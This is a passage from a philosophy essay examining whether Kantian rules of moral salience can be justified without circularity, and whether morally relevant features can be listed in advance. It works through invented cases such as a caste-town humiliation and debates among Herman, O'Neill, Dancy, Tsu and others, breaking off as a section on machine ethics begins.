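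Even if Gantman and Van Bavel are right about the words, their experiments differ greatly from the subway case. Recognising the word "betray" on a screen is a different skill from recognising a betrayal. Speed of recognition is also a poor guide to whether someone has learned the right thing. After years of listening for secrets, the office gossip may spot one sooner than Daniel does.

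## Can the rules of moral salience be justified without arguing in a circle?

Daniel learned at home to notice when he is about to pass on a confidence. Most readers will think he learned the right thing, but it is surprisingly hard for a Kantian to say what makes it right. The rules of moral salience (RMS) supply the descriptions that the CI procedure tests, so it is hard to see how anyone could use the procedure to check the rules.

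1. The CI procedure tests maxims, which describe an act and its circumstances.
2. The RMS determine which features an agent puts into the description.
3. So the procedure gives sound verdicts only if the RMS are sound.
4. The RMS are sound only if they pick out the features that really matter morally.
5. For a Kantian, the moral law determines which features really matter.
6. People can find out what the moral law requires only by using the CI procedure.
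7. Therefore, anyone who tries to show that the RMS are sound must rely on verdicts that are sound only if the RMS are.

A circular argument can have a true conclusion, but circular arguments support bad rules just as well as good ones, because each set of rules is tested only against itself.

### A street where some people carry their shoes

Anton belongs to the upper caste of a small town, and Vera belongs to the lower one. Lower-caste people must take off their shoes and carry them when they pass an upper-caste house. Anton learned as a child to notice caste. He can tell it from the way someone ties a scarf, and he knows at once if a lower-caste person has touched his cup. He also learned that hitting anybody, of either caste, needs a good reason. But nobody taught him to notice humiliation. He knows that people dislike looking foolish, but he gives this about as much moral thought as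 their dislike of rain.

One morning Vera walks past Anton's house in her shoes, with her daughter beside her. Anton calls Vera back and makes her walk past again barefoot. His maxim is "when a lower-caste person passes my house in shoes, I will send her back to take them off, in order to keep the street as it should be". If every householder did this, the street would be as Anton thinks it should be, so there is no contradiction in conception. He can also will such a world, because he will never have to take off his own shoes, so the maxim passes.

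Caste belongs in Anton's maxim by O'Neill's standard, since he would not have stopped an upper-caste woman. So he has not cheated by mentioning it, though it may seem that he has. His rules mark caste as morally relevant, and the law he imagines never applies to him in Vera's position.

The procedure gives Anton some protection against wrongly marking a feature as morally salient. Suppose a lower-caste child falls over outside his house, and he hesitates because carrying her home would mean touching her. He includes the touching in his maxim, which is to carry a hurt child home, even if he has to touch her, so that she reaches her mother. If everyone did this, hurt children would get home, and he can easily will that. So he may pick her up. But humiliation never gets into any of his maxims, so the procedure can't show him that he has failed to mark it.

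### Leaving the rules to upbringing

One could avoid the circle by saying that the RMS need no justification, because they are simply what a society teaches its children. Vaccarino Bremner describes Herman's rules as contingent and dependent on culture and education. Herman says something similar about moral literacy in her Tanner Lectures, where she says that each culture has its own "lexicon" of basic wrongs and injuries, and that a person can be morally literate without being even minimally decent.

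Learning a rule by accident of birth doesn't count against the rule. Daniel learned his multiplication tables that way too, and they are still correct. But a mathematician can show that they are correct without mentioning Daniel's school. Someone who leaves the RMS to upbringing has no comparable way to show whose rules are correct, since Anton and Daniel both got theirs from their parents.

O'Neill therefore asks what shows that the rules pick out the relevant descriptions, and warns that resting moral judgement on the rules alone risks relativism. She reports that Herman also looks for a foundation connecting the rules to the rest of Kant's moral philosophy, because without one Herman would be attributing an incoherent account of practical reasoning to him.

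O'Neill puts the same question to McDowell, for whom it is at least as hard to answer. If a good upbringing teaches people to see situations correctly, someone has to say which upbringings are good, and the people of Anton's town will say that theirs is. Vaccarino Bremner notes that McDowell thinks a badly brought-up person would need something like a "conversion" to see situations correctly, and that the particularist Jonathan Dancy thinks it is probably too late for most adults. So giving up Kant's procedure would not help Anton.

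### What does the fact of reason contain?

Herman herself responds by denying that people can reach the moral law only through the procedure. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that our consciousness of being bound by the moral law is a *fact of reason*, which he does not derive from anything prior. Chung notes in *Kant and the Fact of Reason* that many readers think Kant abandoned his attempt in the *Groundwork* to justify morality from freedom when he made this claim.

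Anton can illustrate Herman's use of this idea. Before he tests any maxim, he is aware that he ought to do some things whether he wants to or not. In being aware of this, he understands himself as someone who can act for reasons and answer for what he does. That is already a conception of a person, and it suggests that the rules should mark the ways people can damage or support each other's ability to act for reasons. Lying is clearly one way to damage it, since people depend on what others tell them. Humiliation is plausibly another, because a woman who is regularly belittled in public will find it harder to refuse things, speak up, or get anyone to take her plans seriously.

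Vaccarino Bremner objects that Kant does not use the fact of reason in this way. In the passage where he introduces it, he moves without explicit transition to the formula of universal law, which he calls the fundamental law of pure practical reason. By "moral law" he may therefore mean that formula. In that case, Anton is conscious only of a requirement to universalise his maxims, and the rules still lack a justification. She has some sympathy with Herman's reading but finds the textual evidence too thin to support the rules. O'Neill also doubts the reading, because she thinks these passages are about the status of practical reason, not judgement.

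The objection is strong as a claim about what Kant wrote. Herman could reply that a Kantian may go further than Kant did, but Anton's conscience would still be a problem for her. He goes out to keep the street in order on freezing mornings, when he would rather stay by the stove, because he feels bound to, and this duty feels no different to him from his duty to tell the truth. To separate his real duties from the ones his town has given him, he needs to know which demands would hold for any rational agent, and the obvious Kantian way to find out is to universalise.

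The conception of a person may also be too thin to help Vera. Herman's minimal moral capacity begins with the difference between persons and things, and Anton knows that difference. He speaks to Vera, expects her to understand him, and blames her for wearing her shoes, none of which he would do with her handcart. Herman allows that the moral status of persons can consist of absolute protections or of something much weaker, like a "thumb on some scale". Anton's town gives Vera the weaker kind of status. He needs a reason to hit her, but it need not be as good as the reason he would need to hit a neighbour.

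Herman needs persons to be moral equals to condemn what Anton does at the gate. Yet in the same lectures, she suggests that the moral equality of persons was once "conceptually inaccessible", meaning that people had no way of thinking about it. If so, people can be conscious of the moral law without grasping that it covers everyone equally, just as they can follow rules of grammar that they could never state. But then someone or something other than the fact of reason has to bring this equality to Anton's attention, which is what he needed the fact of reason to do.

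The Notre Dame review of Herman's essays raises a related doubt. Because Herman's starting point is so Kantian, the reviewer is not surprised when she concludes that moral literacy and Kant's values fit together well. Someone who did not start with Kant might say that her argument is still circular, even if the circle is larger.

### Can the Formula of Humanity check the rules?

A Kantian might use one of Kant's formulas to choose the descriptions that another formula tests. Tsu reads Herman this way. On his reading, a feature belongs on her list if it is relevant to treating people as ends, as the Formula of Humanity requires, so the list includes stealing, lying, killing and helping but not the colour of someone's shoelaces. Anton's neighbours would then have left out something important, because treating a woman as an occasion to show everyone who ranks above whom is hard to reconcile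 with treating her as an end.

This reading avoids the circle as stated. The Formula of Humanity does not test universalised maxims, so a rule can be correct because of that formula without depending on the CI procedure's verdicts. The reading may not fit Herman's view perfectly, since the Notre Dame reviewer reads her as insisting that the Formula of Universal Law comes first in deliberation. But she could say that people use the Formula of Humanity to assess the rules when they have time to reflect, and the universal law test to decide what to do when they have to act.

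However, Anton must be able to apply the Formula of Humanity before he can use it to correct anything. He might agree with every word of it and sincerely say that he treats Vera as an end because he speaks to her politely, pays her on time for doing his washing, and lets her live in the way proper to her caste. He will not see that calling her back was disrespectful until he sees that it humiliated her.

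Superson, in *Privilege, Immorality, and Responsibility for Attending to the "Facts about Humanity"*, argues that this kind of blindness is common. She means the facts Kantians care about most, namely that all persons are rational and autonomous, have dignity and deserve respect. Some privileged people overlook these facts about their subordinates, and Superson thinks this omission is at the root of sexist immorality. She holds the privileged responsible for knowing the facts and acting on them. Vaccarino Bremner also cites work by Charles Mills on how racist bias affects the way people apply the Formula of Humanity. If Superson is right, Anton is to blame for what he missed, but blaming him does not explain how he could have seen it.

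The numbered argument fails to distinguish what makes a rule of salience correct from how anyone can find out that it is correct. The Formula of Humanity gives a Kantian a good account of what makes a rule correct. Humiliation matters because it degrades someone with the capacity to set her own ends, and it would matter even if nobody in the town ever noticed. But the formula doesn't explain how to find out which rules are correct, because the people who apply it still have to notice what they are doing to each other.

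### How much work is left for the test?

O'Neill's suspicion that the RMS make the categorical imperative largely unnecessary is now more pressing, because each attempt to justify the rules gives them more moral content. If the rules are only a town's habits of attention, much of the moral reasoning still depends on the categorical imperative, but nobody has any reason to trust the descriptions it is applied to. A Kantian can trust those descriptions if she justifies the rules by what respect for persons requires. But then someone who understands why humiliation is on the list hardly needs to imagine a world of shoe-carrying to see that Anton should have left Vera alone.

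A defender of the procedure can point out that someone can know a feature matters without knowing what to do about it. Suppose fever is spreading in the town, and a doctor has asked people coming from the riverside, where mostly lower-caste people live, to leave their shoes outside the clinic. A nurse has to stop a woman at the door in front of other people. From the rule of moral salience, the nurse knows that humiliation is a danger here, but not whether she may stop the woman. She could sensibly ask whether she would be willing to have everyone who came from an infected place, including herself, stopped in the same way. She would be, as long as the rule about shoes applied to all of them.

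This leaves the procedure a real but modest role, much smaller than the one Kant seems to claim for it when he says that even an inexperienced person can find out what to do by testing his maxim.

### Revising rules and judgements against each other

Some philosophers would accept that the rules and the test depend on each other but deny that this is a fault. *Reflective equilibrium* is John Rawls's term for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. No principle or judgement is the foundation for the rest, and people may revise any of them.

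A Kantian could treat the RMS in this way. She would describe acts using the rules she has, test the maxims, and compare the results with judgements she is confident about. When Daniel's kind maxim seemed to permit his lie to the manager, most readers probably looked for something the maxim had left out, and found the falsehood, rather than concluding that the lie was fine. In another case, they might accept the test's result and change their judgement instead.

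The first makers of thermometers had a similar problem. They wanted to use the boiling point of water to mark their scales, but they needed a thermometer to find out whether water always boils at the same temperature. Crude instruments were good enough to show that the boiling point changes with air pressure, and makers could then correct for the pressure. Their reasoning was circular, but this did no harm because the readings could differ from what they expected.

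In Anton's town, there may be no judgments that conflict with the rules. His neighbours judge that he acted properly, their rules support that judgment, and his maxim passed the test. Their views are already in equilibrium, and adding a rule about humiliation would disturb it. Rawls wanted people to consider rival principles as well as their own, but the upper caste are unlikely to look for alternatives to an arrangement in which they have noticed nothing wrong.

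Even an obvious conflict might not lead Anton's neighbours to revise anything. Herman argues in the Tanner Lectures that people can reflect on their values only if they hold them in a form that is open to evaluation, and that whether they do is a contingent fact about their society. People who value consistency will see a conflict between two rules as a reason to change one of them. But she can imagine people with a rigid code who accept such conflicts as a burden, perhaps a test of faith or proof of human frailty. If the neighbours see their customs this way, they could admit that the rule about shoes is hard on Vera and still keep it with a clear conscience.

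### Vaccarino Bremner on learning from particulars

Vaccarino Bremner also has rules and cases correct each other, but she takes her model from the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where Kant discusses how people study living things. Investigators begin with a very general maxim, such as "nature does nothing in vain", which they use as a guide and not as a proven truth. They then find an organism whose parts all seem to serve one another, and they cannot make sense of it as a mere mechanism. This leads them to a narrower maxim, to judge organisms as if their parts had purposes. The narrower maxim makes the general one more definite and helps them decide what to look at next.

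This is reflective judgment, which starts from a particular and looks for a general rule to fit it. Vaccarino Bremner proposes that people form moral maxims in much the same way. The moral law guides them but does not determine what their maxims contain. They form their maxims from what they find in their circumstances and revise them when something does not fit. She calls this a "two-way dependence" between universals and particulars.

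In her example, Marisol spends a dinner talking excitedly about new career opportunities to her friend Lamar, who has just lost his job. Marisol's maxim of sharing good news with a friend passes the test, and she thinks of doing so as part of being a good friend. If she attends to Lamar's discomfort, she may see that she is really bragging. She then revises her maxim and understands a little better what friendship requires.

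Sometimes it takes a group to find the new description. Members of a women's collective at Cornell University coined the term "sexual harassment" after comparing their experiences and deciding to make a political issue of them. Vaccarino Bremner points out that a woman who had thought of her reaction as badly controlled rage could now think of it as fighting back against a harasser, and that this might change what she did next.

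This is an attractive account of how people improve their rules, and it explains why the dependence need not be vicious. Marisol uses her idea of friendship to see what is wrong with her maxim, then uses what she sees to improve that idea. But Vaccarino Bremner leaves the hardest step to Marisol, who "has to notice" the conflict between what she is doing and what she thinks she is doing. She can notice it because she already knows what bragging is and cares how her friends feel, advantages that Anton lacks with Vera.

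The comparison with biology also fails in an important respect. An investigator who tries to explain a living thing as a machine will find out that she has failed, because she wanted to understand it and still does not. Anton meets no such failure when he sends Vera back, because he wanted the street in order and he got it. As he sees it, Vera's humiliation does not get in the way of anything he is trying to do.

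### What could make Anton change his rules?

Suppose a mill opens outside the town some months later and hires lower-caste women. Vera takes a job there and no longer needs Anton's washing. The next time he calls her back, she stays where she is and tells him that when he did it in front of her daughter last time, she would rather he had hit her.

His rules did not lead him to expect this. They mark hitting as an injury, and Vera has just ranked something they don't mark above it. He can't dismiss what she says by appealing to his upbringing, because she is relying on part of it herself.

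On Herman's view, Anton does not need to understand the complaint before he responds to it. She thinks people have a basic moral motive to fall back on when their settled character doesn't help. Someone who faces an unfamiliar claim may not know how to respond well, but he can usually take the claim itself as a reason to stop what he is doing. So Anton can let Vera go by in her shoes while he thinks.

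He then has to find what being hit and being sent back have in common. It isn't pain, since nobody hurt her feet. He may remember a schoolmaster who made him stand on a bench while the other boys laughed, and that he would have preferred the cane. If he connects the two, he has a general description, something like "making a person small in front of others". He has done what Vaccarino Bremner describes, and his town has the start of a new rule of salience.

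But when Anton adds the humiliation to his maxim, the maxim still passes. He can will "When a lower-caste person passes in shoes, I will make her small in front of others, in order to keep the street as it should be" as a law as comfortably as before, because he will never be lower-caste. Marking humiliation as salient is not enough while caste remains a reason for inflicting it. Anton also has to ask what caste has to do with it, and Vera will probably ask him first. If he can only say that people have always carried their shoes on this street, he doesn't know what the rule is for. Herman compares a rule like that to a blank peg in a complicated building. Pulling it out may change nothing or bring the whole building down.

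His neighbours will fear the second. Herman recalls people complaining that "no one knows what the rules are anymore" after Anita Hill testified in 1991 that a Supreme Court nominee had sexually harassed her. Herman thinks that worrying about the rules helped them avoid thinking about what the rules protected. Anton may also find it hard to do better on his own. If he tells Vera she can keep her shoes on, she may suspect a trap, and the man next door will still send her back.

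The man next door complains too, saying that the sight of Vera in her shoes insults him. If a complaint is a reason to stop, Anton now has a reason to stop Vera. Herman accepts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's point that the abilities people need to recognise sound new claims also help them resist bad ones. The relevant ability here is justifying things to others in terms they can share. Vera's complaint is about something that Anton and his neighbour would both hate to go through, while the neighbour's depends on his ranking above her, which she disputes.

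This is a good reason to side with Vera, but it assumes that people owe her a justification she could accept. The neighbour may deny that and say he owes her an instruction instead, as he would a child, and no argument about maxims will force him to take it back. A Kantian can reply that the neighbour already holds Vera responsible for breaking the rule, and that it is odd to do so while refusing to hear her side. That might move Anton, who has begun to wonder. But the reply relies on the same idea of a person that Herman hoped to find in the fact of reason, so it is not a neutral proof.

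The RMS therefore have no justification that would convince everybody regardless of what each person has learned to notice. A Kantian can still have good reason to trust some rules more than others. Daniel's rules have survived objections from the people they affect, or could change in response to them, whereas Anton's lasted largely because nobody in Vera's position could risk objecting. Herman says that moral change often begins with causes such as economic disruption, migration or a shift in political power rather than with anybody's reasoning. Without the mill, Vera would probably have picked up her shoes and said nothing, as Ruth said nothing after Martin's meeting.

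## Can the morally relevant features be listed in advance?

Anton learned from Vera's complaint to look out for humiliation, and he may learn from the next complaint to look out for something else. If only a few things matter morally, someone could in principle give him a complete list.

Philosophers have tried to list the morally relevant features. In 1930, W. D. Ross recognised seven, among them keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming people. Bernard Gert later listed features that bear on whether someone may break a moral rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one of these is whether the person breaks the rule intentionally or only knowingly, and that people who see no moral difference between the two would leave it off the list. Most of the other features refer to moral rules Gert has already defended, so his list is of little use to a reader who rejects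 those rules.

Particularists and *generalists* disagree about, among other things, whether a list of morally relevant features could ever be complete. Generalists hold that picking out what matters morally essentially depends on general rules.

### Pain, punishment and a wrongful conviction

Jonathan Dancy is a leading defender of particularism. Vaccarino Bremner reproduces a chain of judgements from Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). The chain runs roughly as follows.

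1. Someone who causes another person pain is doing wrong.
2. If the pain is a lawful punishment for a recognised offence, she is not doing wrong.
3. If it is such a punishment, but the court convicted the person unjustly, she is doing wrong after all.

Each step adds a fact, and the earlier facts stay true. A prison officer who checked only the statute and the sentence would be right about both but would still reach the wrong verdict.

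Dancy takes chains like this to support *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature which counts against an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count in the act's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, and a stronger one if the mood is too sombre, but it may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive.

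The chain alone does not establish holism, because its steps are verdicts on whole acts. Pain could count against the punishment throughout and be outweighed at the second step. Suppose two lawful punishments deter crime equally well and one hurts less. Most people would choose the milder one, which suggests that they still count the pain against the harsher one. *Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's book, makes a related point about beings that cannot reason, such as most animals. It is hard to deny that causing them to suffer always counts against an act.

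Someone who thinks murderers deserve to suffer would not choose the milder punishment, but she can still hold that pain has the same value everywhere. *In the balance* (Fehige 2005) shows this with arithmetic. Suppose a murder is worth −10, the murderer's pain −2, and the combination of the two an extra +3. The punished murder then comes to −9 and the unpunished one to −10, so punishment is better even though pain counts as −2 wherever it occurs. But the list of morally relevant features must now include combinations as well as single features, which makes it longer, since twenty features already form 190 pairs.

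Generalists also deny that holism rules out a list. They could turn Dancy's chain into the single rule that causing pain is wrong unless it is the lawful punishment of a justly convicted person. Dancy replies that if holism is true, a rule that happened to cover every case would be a "cosmic accident". That may be a problem for a philosopher who wants principles to explain why acts are wrong, but it need not be one for Anton, who could use the list even if it worked by accident.

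So Dancy's chain shows that short rules about pain have exceptions, but not that the exceptions are endless. Another weakness of the repaired rule is that nobody can apply it without knowing what makes a conviction just.

### Do humiliations have anything else in common?

In a 1981 paper, McDowell suggested that it may never be possible to define some moral words in non-moral terms. He accepts that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. But he says it doesn't follow that all the situations a moral word covers share anything that people could state without moral language. Other philosophers call this idea *shapelessness*.

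Humiliation is a morally relevant feature that plausibly can't be captured by a list of outward signs. Martin humiliated someone by putting a page on a screen, Anton by sending a woman back along a street, and a schoolmaster by standing a boy on a bench. The boy's classmates laughed at him, but humiliation doesn't require laughter, since nobody laughed at Vera. Nor is an audience enough, since a man whose colleagues stand him on a chair and sing to him on his birthday may enjoy it. Someone with no idea of humiliation could study films of all these scenes and still not know which new ones were humiliating.

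This may only show that the definition is hard to find. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* separates two claims. The weaker is that no non-moral pattern is part of what a moral word means. The stronger is that no such pattern exists at all. Only the stronger claim would rule out a list in non-moral terms, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it. McDowell himself claims only to remove a prejudice against the stronger claim. Väyrynen adds that if moral words are shapeless, many other words probably are too. Perhaps what all pains or all beliefs have in common can be described only in psychological terms.

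Even when the things a word covers have little in common, a short list may be enough to identify them. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of "jade", which people apply consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. Tsu thinks the pattern "either jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial to trouble a particularist. But a buyer with a laboratory could use that list of two to identify every piece of jade in a shop. To rule out a list of morally relevant features, particularists would have to show that no list of manageable length could cover all the cases.

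Shapelessness is also no objection to a list that uses moral words. Anton can write down "humiliation" even if humiliations have nothing else in common, but he will have difficulty recognising them.

### The yellow shoelaces

Tsu uses both ideas against Herman in his 2020 article. He argues that human beings can hold only a finite number of rules of moral salience (RMS) in mind, but almost any feature can matter in the right setting. Herman's list does not mention shoelaces or days of the week. But if a man promises his girlfriend that he will wear yellow shoelaces on their date, the colour of his laces matters. The day of the week may matter if the funeral of a friend who died saving his life is on Tuesday.

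Tsu is unconvinced by the obvious reply that the promise matters, not the shoelaces, partly because the laces themselves strike him as salient. He also argues that the reply would allow someone to take a promise seriously while seeing no importance in what he had promised to do. It would be odd for the man to say he cares about his promise but not about his laces.

The reply is better than Tsu allows. If the girlfriend says she now prefers green, green matters instead of yellow. If she says he can wear what he likes, no colour matters. The promise explains both changes, so a list that includes promises does not need a separate entry for each colour. *Ethics without reasons?* similarly criticises Dancy for using examples of reasons that depend on more basic ones.

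But Herman's rules are about *salience*, so a reply about *relevance* is not enough. Knowing that the promise makes the colour relevant will not help the man unless he thinks of it as he opens the drawer. Herman could say that anyone committed to keeping promises learns to watch for whatever he has promised. Tsu answers with his point about tiredness, but tired people overlook things on every account of moral perception, including his own. Tiredness shows that people with the right rules can still fail to notice what the rules cover, which is a much smaller problem for Herman than an infinite list would be.

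Tsu also looks for cases where Herman's rules mark something that doesn't matter. A game called Bluffing allows players to lie, so he thinks a lie in the game is not particularly salient. He thinks the same about the pain when a nurse takes blood for a cholesterol test. He argues that because Herman's rules leave out exceptions, they may produce "moral hallucination", in which people see moral importance where there is none.

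The pain of a needle is a weak example of a feature losing its moral relevance, because it still matters a little. A considerate nurse warns the patient, finds the vein before she starts, and apologises if she has to try again. Lying in a game is a better example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Lance and Margaret Little propose that moral generalisations hold under normal conditions, and that a game in which deception is part of the fun is not normal. The rule against lying loses its usual point at the card table, so there is no wrongness to outweigh.

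Even so, players have to know which lies are part of the game. Suppose a player who is losing badly says that his wife has just phoned from the hospital and he must leave. If this is false, the others will not accept that he was only bluffing. Someone who has stopped noticing lies because she is playing cards may miss this one, so a rule that flags lying in every case is still useful during a card game.

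### A rule for applying the rule

Someone can know that promises matter without knowing what counts as a promise. The regress that threatened Herman's rules also threatens any list of morally relevant features. Kant saw the problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781): someone has to judge whether a rule covers a case, and a second rule for deciding this would itself need judgement to apply.

Suppose Daniel adds a rule that something is a confidence if the speaker asked him not to repeat it. Ruth had asked him explicitly, but the next colleague just lowers her voice and glances at the door. He could add a rule about lowered voices, but people also lower their voices in libraries. At some point he has to recognise a request for secrecy without consulting another rule.

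Kant concludes that people need judgement as well as rules, and that they can develop judgement through practice but cannot acquire it from instruction. Merritt (2011) explains in *Kant on Enlightened Moral Pedagogy* that Kant thinks what a pupil learns from a teacher is "borrowed from the insight of others" until she can use it correctly herself. John Locke had made the point a century earlier, comparing principles taken on trust to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves when the receiver tries to spend it.

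This regress is a serious objection to the hope that a list will replace judgement, but not to the list itself. A guide to edible mushrooms may be complete and correct even though beginners misidentify mushrooms while using it. The regress also arises for every rule, including the rules of logic, so it doesn't show that moral rules are especially weak. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, Kantians could "sleep easily" if the categorical imperative turned out to be no worse off than a basic rule of inference.

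### A million situations

Suppose that only twenty features could ever matter morally, and that each is simply present or absent. If every feature always counted in the same direction and to the same degree, a list of twenty entries would be enough. But if holists are right that any feature may change what the others count for, each combination might need its own entry. Twenty features make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and each additional feature would double the total.

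Daniel is in only one of these situations, so he can ignore the other 1,048,575 entries once he knows which one it is. But to find that out he would have to check all twenty features, and outside this example nobody has told him which twenty to check. The *frame problem*, which philosophers took over from research on artificial intelligence, is the difficulty of deciding what is relevant without checking everything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to take a time bomb off a wagon before pulling the wagon out of a room. In Tsu's summary, the bomb goes off while the robot is still comparing the features of its surroundings with its rules of relevance. Telling the robot to skip the irrelevant features would not help, because it would have to examine every feature to find out whether to skip it.

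Tsu thinks this counts against generalism. If people perceived what matters using rules without exceptions, they would have to check, consciously or not, that none of the conditions built into the rules had arisen. He says that when he promises to meet his wife for dinner, he never thinks to check whether she forced him to promise.

A generalist can answer that people often use rules with exceptions without checking for the exceptions first. In another of Tsu's examples, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety can fly, without first ruling out penguins and ostriches, and takes this back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The philosopher John Horty has developed a logic for such *defaults*, rules that people may rely on until something defeats them. Tsu could likewise assume that he should keep his promise, and reconsider only if something seemed wrong.

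Something still has to alert him when it does seem wrong, and neither side explains this very well. Tsu attributes this ability to people's competence with the idea of moral relevance, which they acquire by sharing a form of life. We learn from this who has the ability, but not how it works. A generalist who says that exceptions come to mind when they are needed doesn't explain how it works either.

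### How could anyone learn a concept without a pattern?

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe a chain much like Dancy's. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then hears that it saved a life and judges it right, but judges it wrong again when she finds out that it cost many more lives. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think there must be a pattern behind such changes of mind. People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argue that the best explanation is that right acts have something in common and that learners have learned to recognize it.

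If the verdict on each of the million combinations were independent of the others, a child who had learned ten thousand verdicts would have covered about one per cent and would have to guess the rest. Children don't have to guess nearly that much, so the verdicts must be connected in some way.

The pattern need not be simple. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common except overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. One game may share a feature with a second, which shares a different feature with a third. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that every game still has at least one feature on a finite list, and they count this as a pattern too.

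Tsu reports an objection from the philosopher Jay Garfield. If the pattern is enormously complex, it is hard to see how people with limited minds could learn it. If it is short and clear, it is odd that nobody has written it down, even for "game". The second half is weaker, since people spoke grammatically for thousands of years before anybody wrote a grammar.

*Connectionism* is another account of learning. It treats the mind as a network of simple units, like neurons, that learns from examples by strengthening some connections and weakening others, without storing any sentence as a rule. The philosopher Paul Churchland argues that moral learners acquire *prototypes* in this way, clusters of features that typical members of a category have and others have only in part. Experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch support the idea of prototypes, since participants were faster to identify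 robins as birds than to identify penguins as birds. Tsu argues that a string of "or"s cannot explain this, because robins and penguins both satisfy it and nothing in it makes the robin a better example.

This is a fair criticism of a definition that only joins features with "or", but a slightly better rule avoids it. Suppose that an act counts as cruel if it has at least three of five central features. That one-sentence rule classifies all 32 possible combinations, sixteen as cruel and sixteen as not. It also explains typicality, because an act with all five features is a clearer example than an act with three. Rosch's result also doesn't show that birds lack a common nature. Penguins have feathers and lay eggs just as robins do, however long people take to classify them.

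McDowell would look for the pattern in the people who classify the cases, since he thinks they share a sense of which cases are alike. Tsu gives a Chinese example of filial piety, in which an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not know why anyone calls them pious, because she would first need to see in them what the son's friends see.

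Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that there is some pattern in how people apply a moral word, because a finite brain can only learn something finite. But the pattern may be too complicated for anyone to state, which would make it useless as a list. It also need not match what really matters, since Anton's neighbours learned their pattern as reliably as anyone and agreed with one another about shoes.

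### What would a wise person have to know?

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge (2006) start from the premise that people with practical wisdom can reliably tell what matters, even in situations they have never met. They argue that nobody with a limited human mind could do this if the features that could matter were infinite, or just too many to manage. They conclude that the features must be few enough for people to state, in principle, in a set of rules. McKeever and Ridge accept holism, but think the conditions that change a feature's importance are also limited and can go into the rules.

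Tsu tries to write the rule for promises. Keeping a promise counts in an act's favour, unless someone forced the promise. But forcing a person to promise not to hurt the innocent seems fine, so the rule needs an exception to its exception. It must also exclude promises to kill a friend's enemy or strangle the neighbour's cat. Adding "unless the promise is to do something immoral" excludes both, but not a promise that the other person has asked you to break, or a foolish promise you made to yourself. Tsu concludes that the rules would soon become unmanageable. A generalist could avoid this by saying that promises count "unless there is a good explanation of why not", but particularists already accept rules like that.

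Some of these exceptions are related. When the other person asks you not to keep a promise, she is releasing you from it, and perhaps a promise to yourself binds so weakly because you can release yourself whenever you like. Someone who understands what promises are for could work out both exceptions without memorising either. This helps McKeever and Ridge, because it shortens the list. But it also means the wise person relies on an understanding of promises that she may never have put into a rule.

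Tsu instead argues that a wise person needs to be sensitive only to the few relevant features that turn up on any one occasion, however many could matter. He compares her to an experienced art critic, who notices what matters in the painting in front of her without a list of everything that could matter in a painting. But the critic doesn't know beforehand which features the next painting will have, so she also has to be sensitive to many that are absent from this one. McKeever and Ridge can still ask how a limited mind could be sensitive to so many features.

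Tsu adds that wise people do not seem to infer what matters from rules, but see that torturing a kitten is cruel as directly as they see that a joke is funny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the generalists' reply that people can also see directly that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules.

The more doubtful part of McKeever and Ridge's argument is how capable they assume wise people to be. Some critics say that wise people may fail in completely unfamiliar situations. A woman who has been an excellent judge of people for forty years may be at a loss when she moves to a country whose manners she doesn't know. If even the wisest people are reliable only in situations that are somewhat familiar, their wisdom does not require a complete set of rules.

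### Rules that people can point to

The philosopher Andy Clark (1996) accepts connectionism and shapelessness but still defends rules. He thinks people need *summary rules*, short statements of how people have judged in the past, to solve moral problems together. He does not claim that people perceive by means of these rules.

In Clark's example, Muslim parents want their daughter excused from school activities that bring her physically close to boys, while the head teacher would rather let the girl decide for herself. Clark says each side has to state the principles behind its position. The principles may conflict, but stating them gives both sides something to discuss.

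Tsu doubts that the discussion has to start from principles. The parents might tell a story from scripture instead, and great moral teachers have often used parables to change how people see things. That is true, but a head teacher may reasonably ask what a parable implies about swimming lessons, and the answer will probably sound like a summary rule. Tsu agrees that such rules are useful, especially in emergencies, when there is no time to deliberate, but he denies that they determine what people perceive.

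The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a harsher view, on which moral principles are at best crutches that a sensitive person would not need, and may even lead her into error. But Martin is not a sensitive person. If his team puts up a notice saying "Ask before you show someone's mistakes", he may still not see what was wrong with that Monday meeting, but he will probably ask Ruth next time. If he forgets, Daniel can point to the notice.

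### Which of these claims conflict?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot be right if moral concepts are shapeless in the stronger sense. Their argument makes it likely that there is some pattern in how people apply moral words, and nobody has yet shown that the things those words correctly apply to have no pattern. McKeever and Ridge also disagree with particularists about whether a wise person's knowledge would fit into a complete and manageable set of rules. Tsu's attempt with promises makes such a set look unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the exceptions are endless.

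Most of the other claims are compatible. Clark can keep his summary rules even if Tsu is right about perception, and Kant's regress would arise even for someone with a perfect list. The yellow shoelaces example doesn't refute Ross, because there may be only a handful of basic considerations, such as promises, harm and gratitude, even if nobody could list all the forms they take.

A short list of that kind would still be useful. It could remind Anton of something his upbringing left out, and settle some arguments about what counts as a reason. But it would not have helped Daniel much at the photocopier, because he already knew that keeping faith with people matters.

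## Who picks out the relevant features in a machine built to follow moral rules?

A computer program doesn't grow up learning which features of a situation matter, as people do. Someone has to specify those features, or give the program a way to find them, before it can follow moral rules. Researchers in *machine ethics*, who try to build programs that reason about right and wrong, have tried both.

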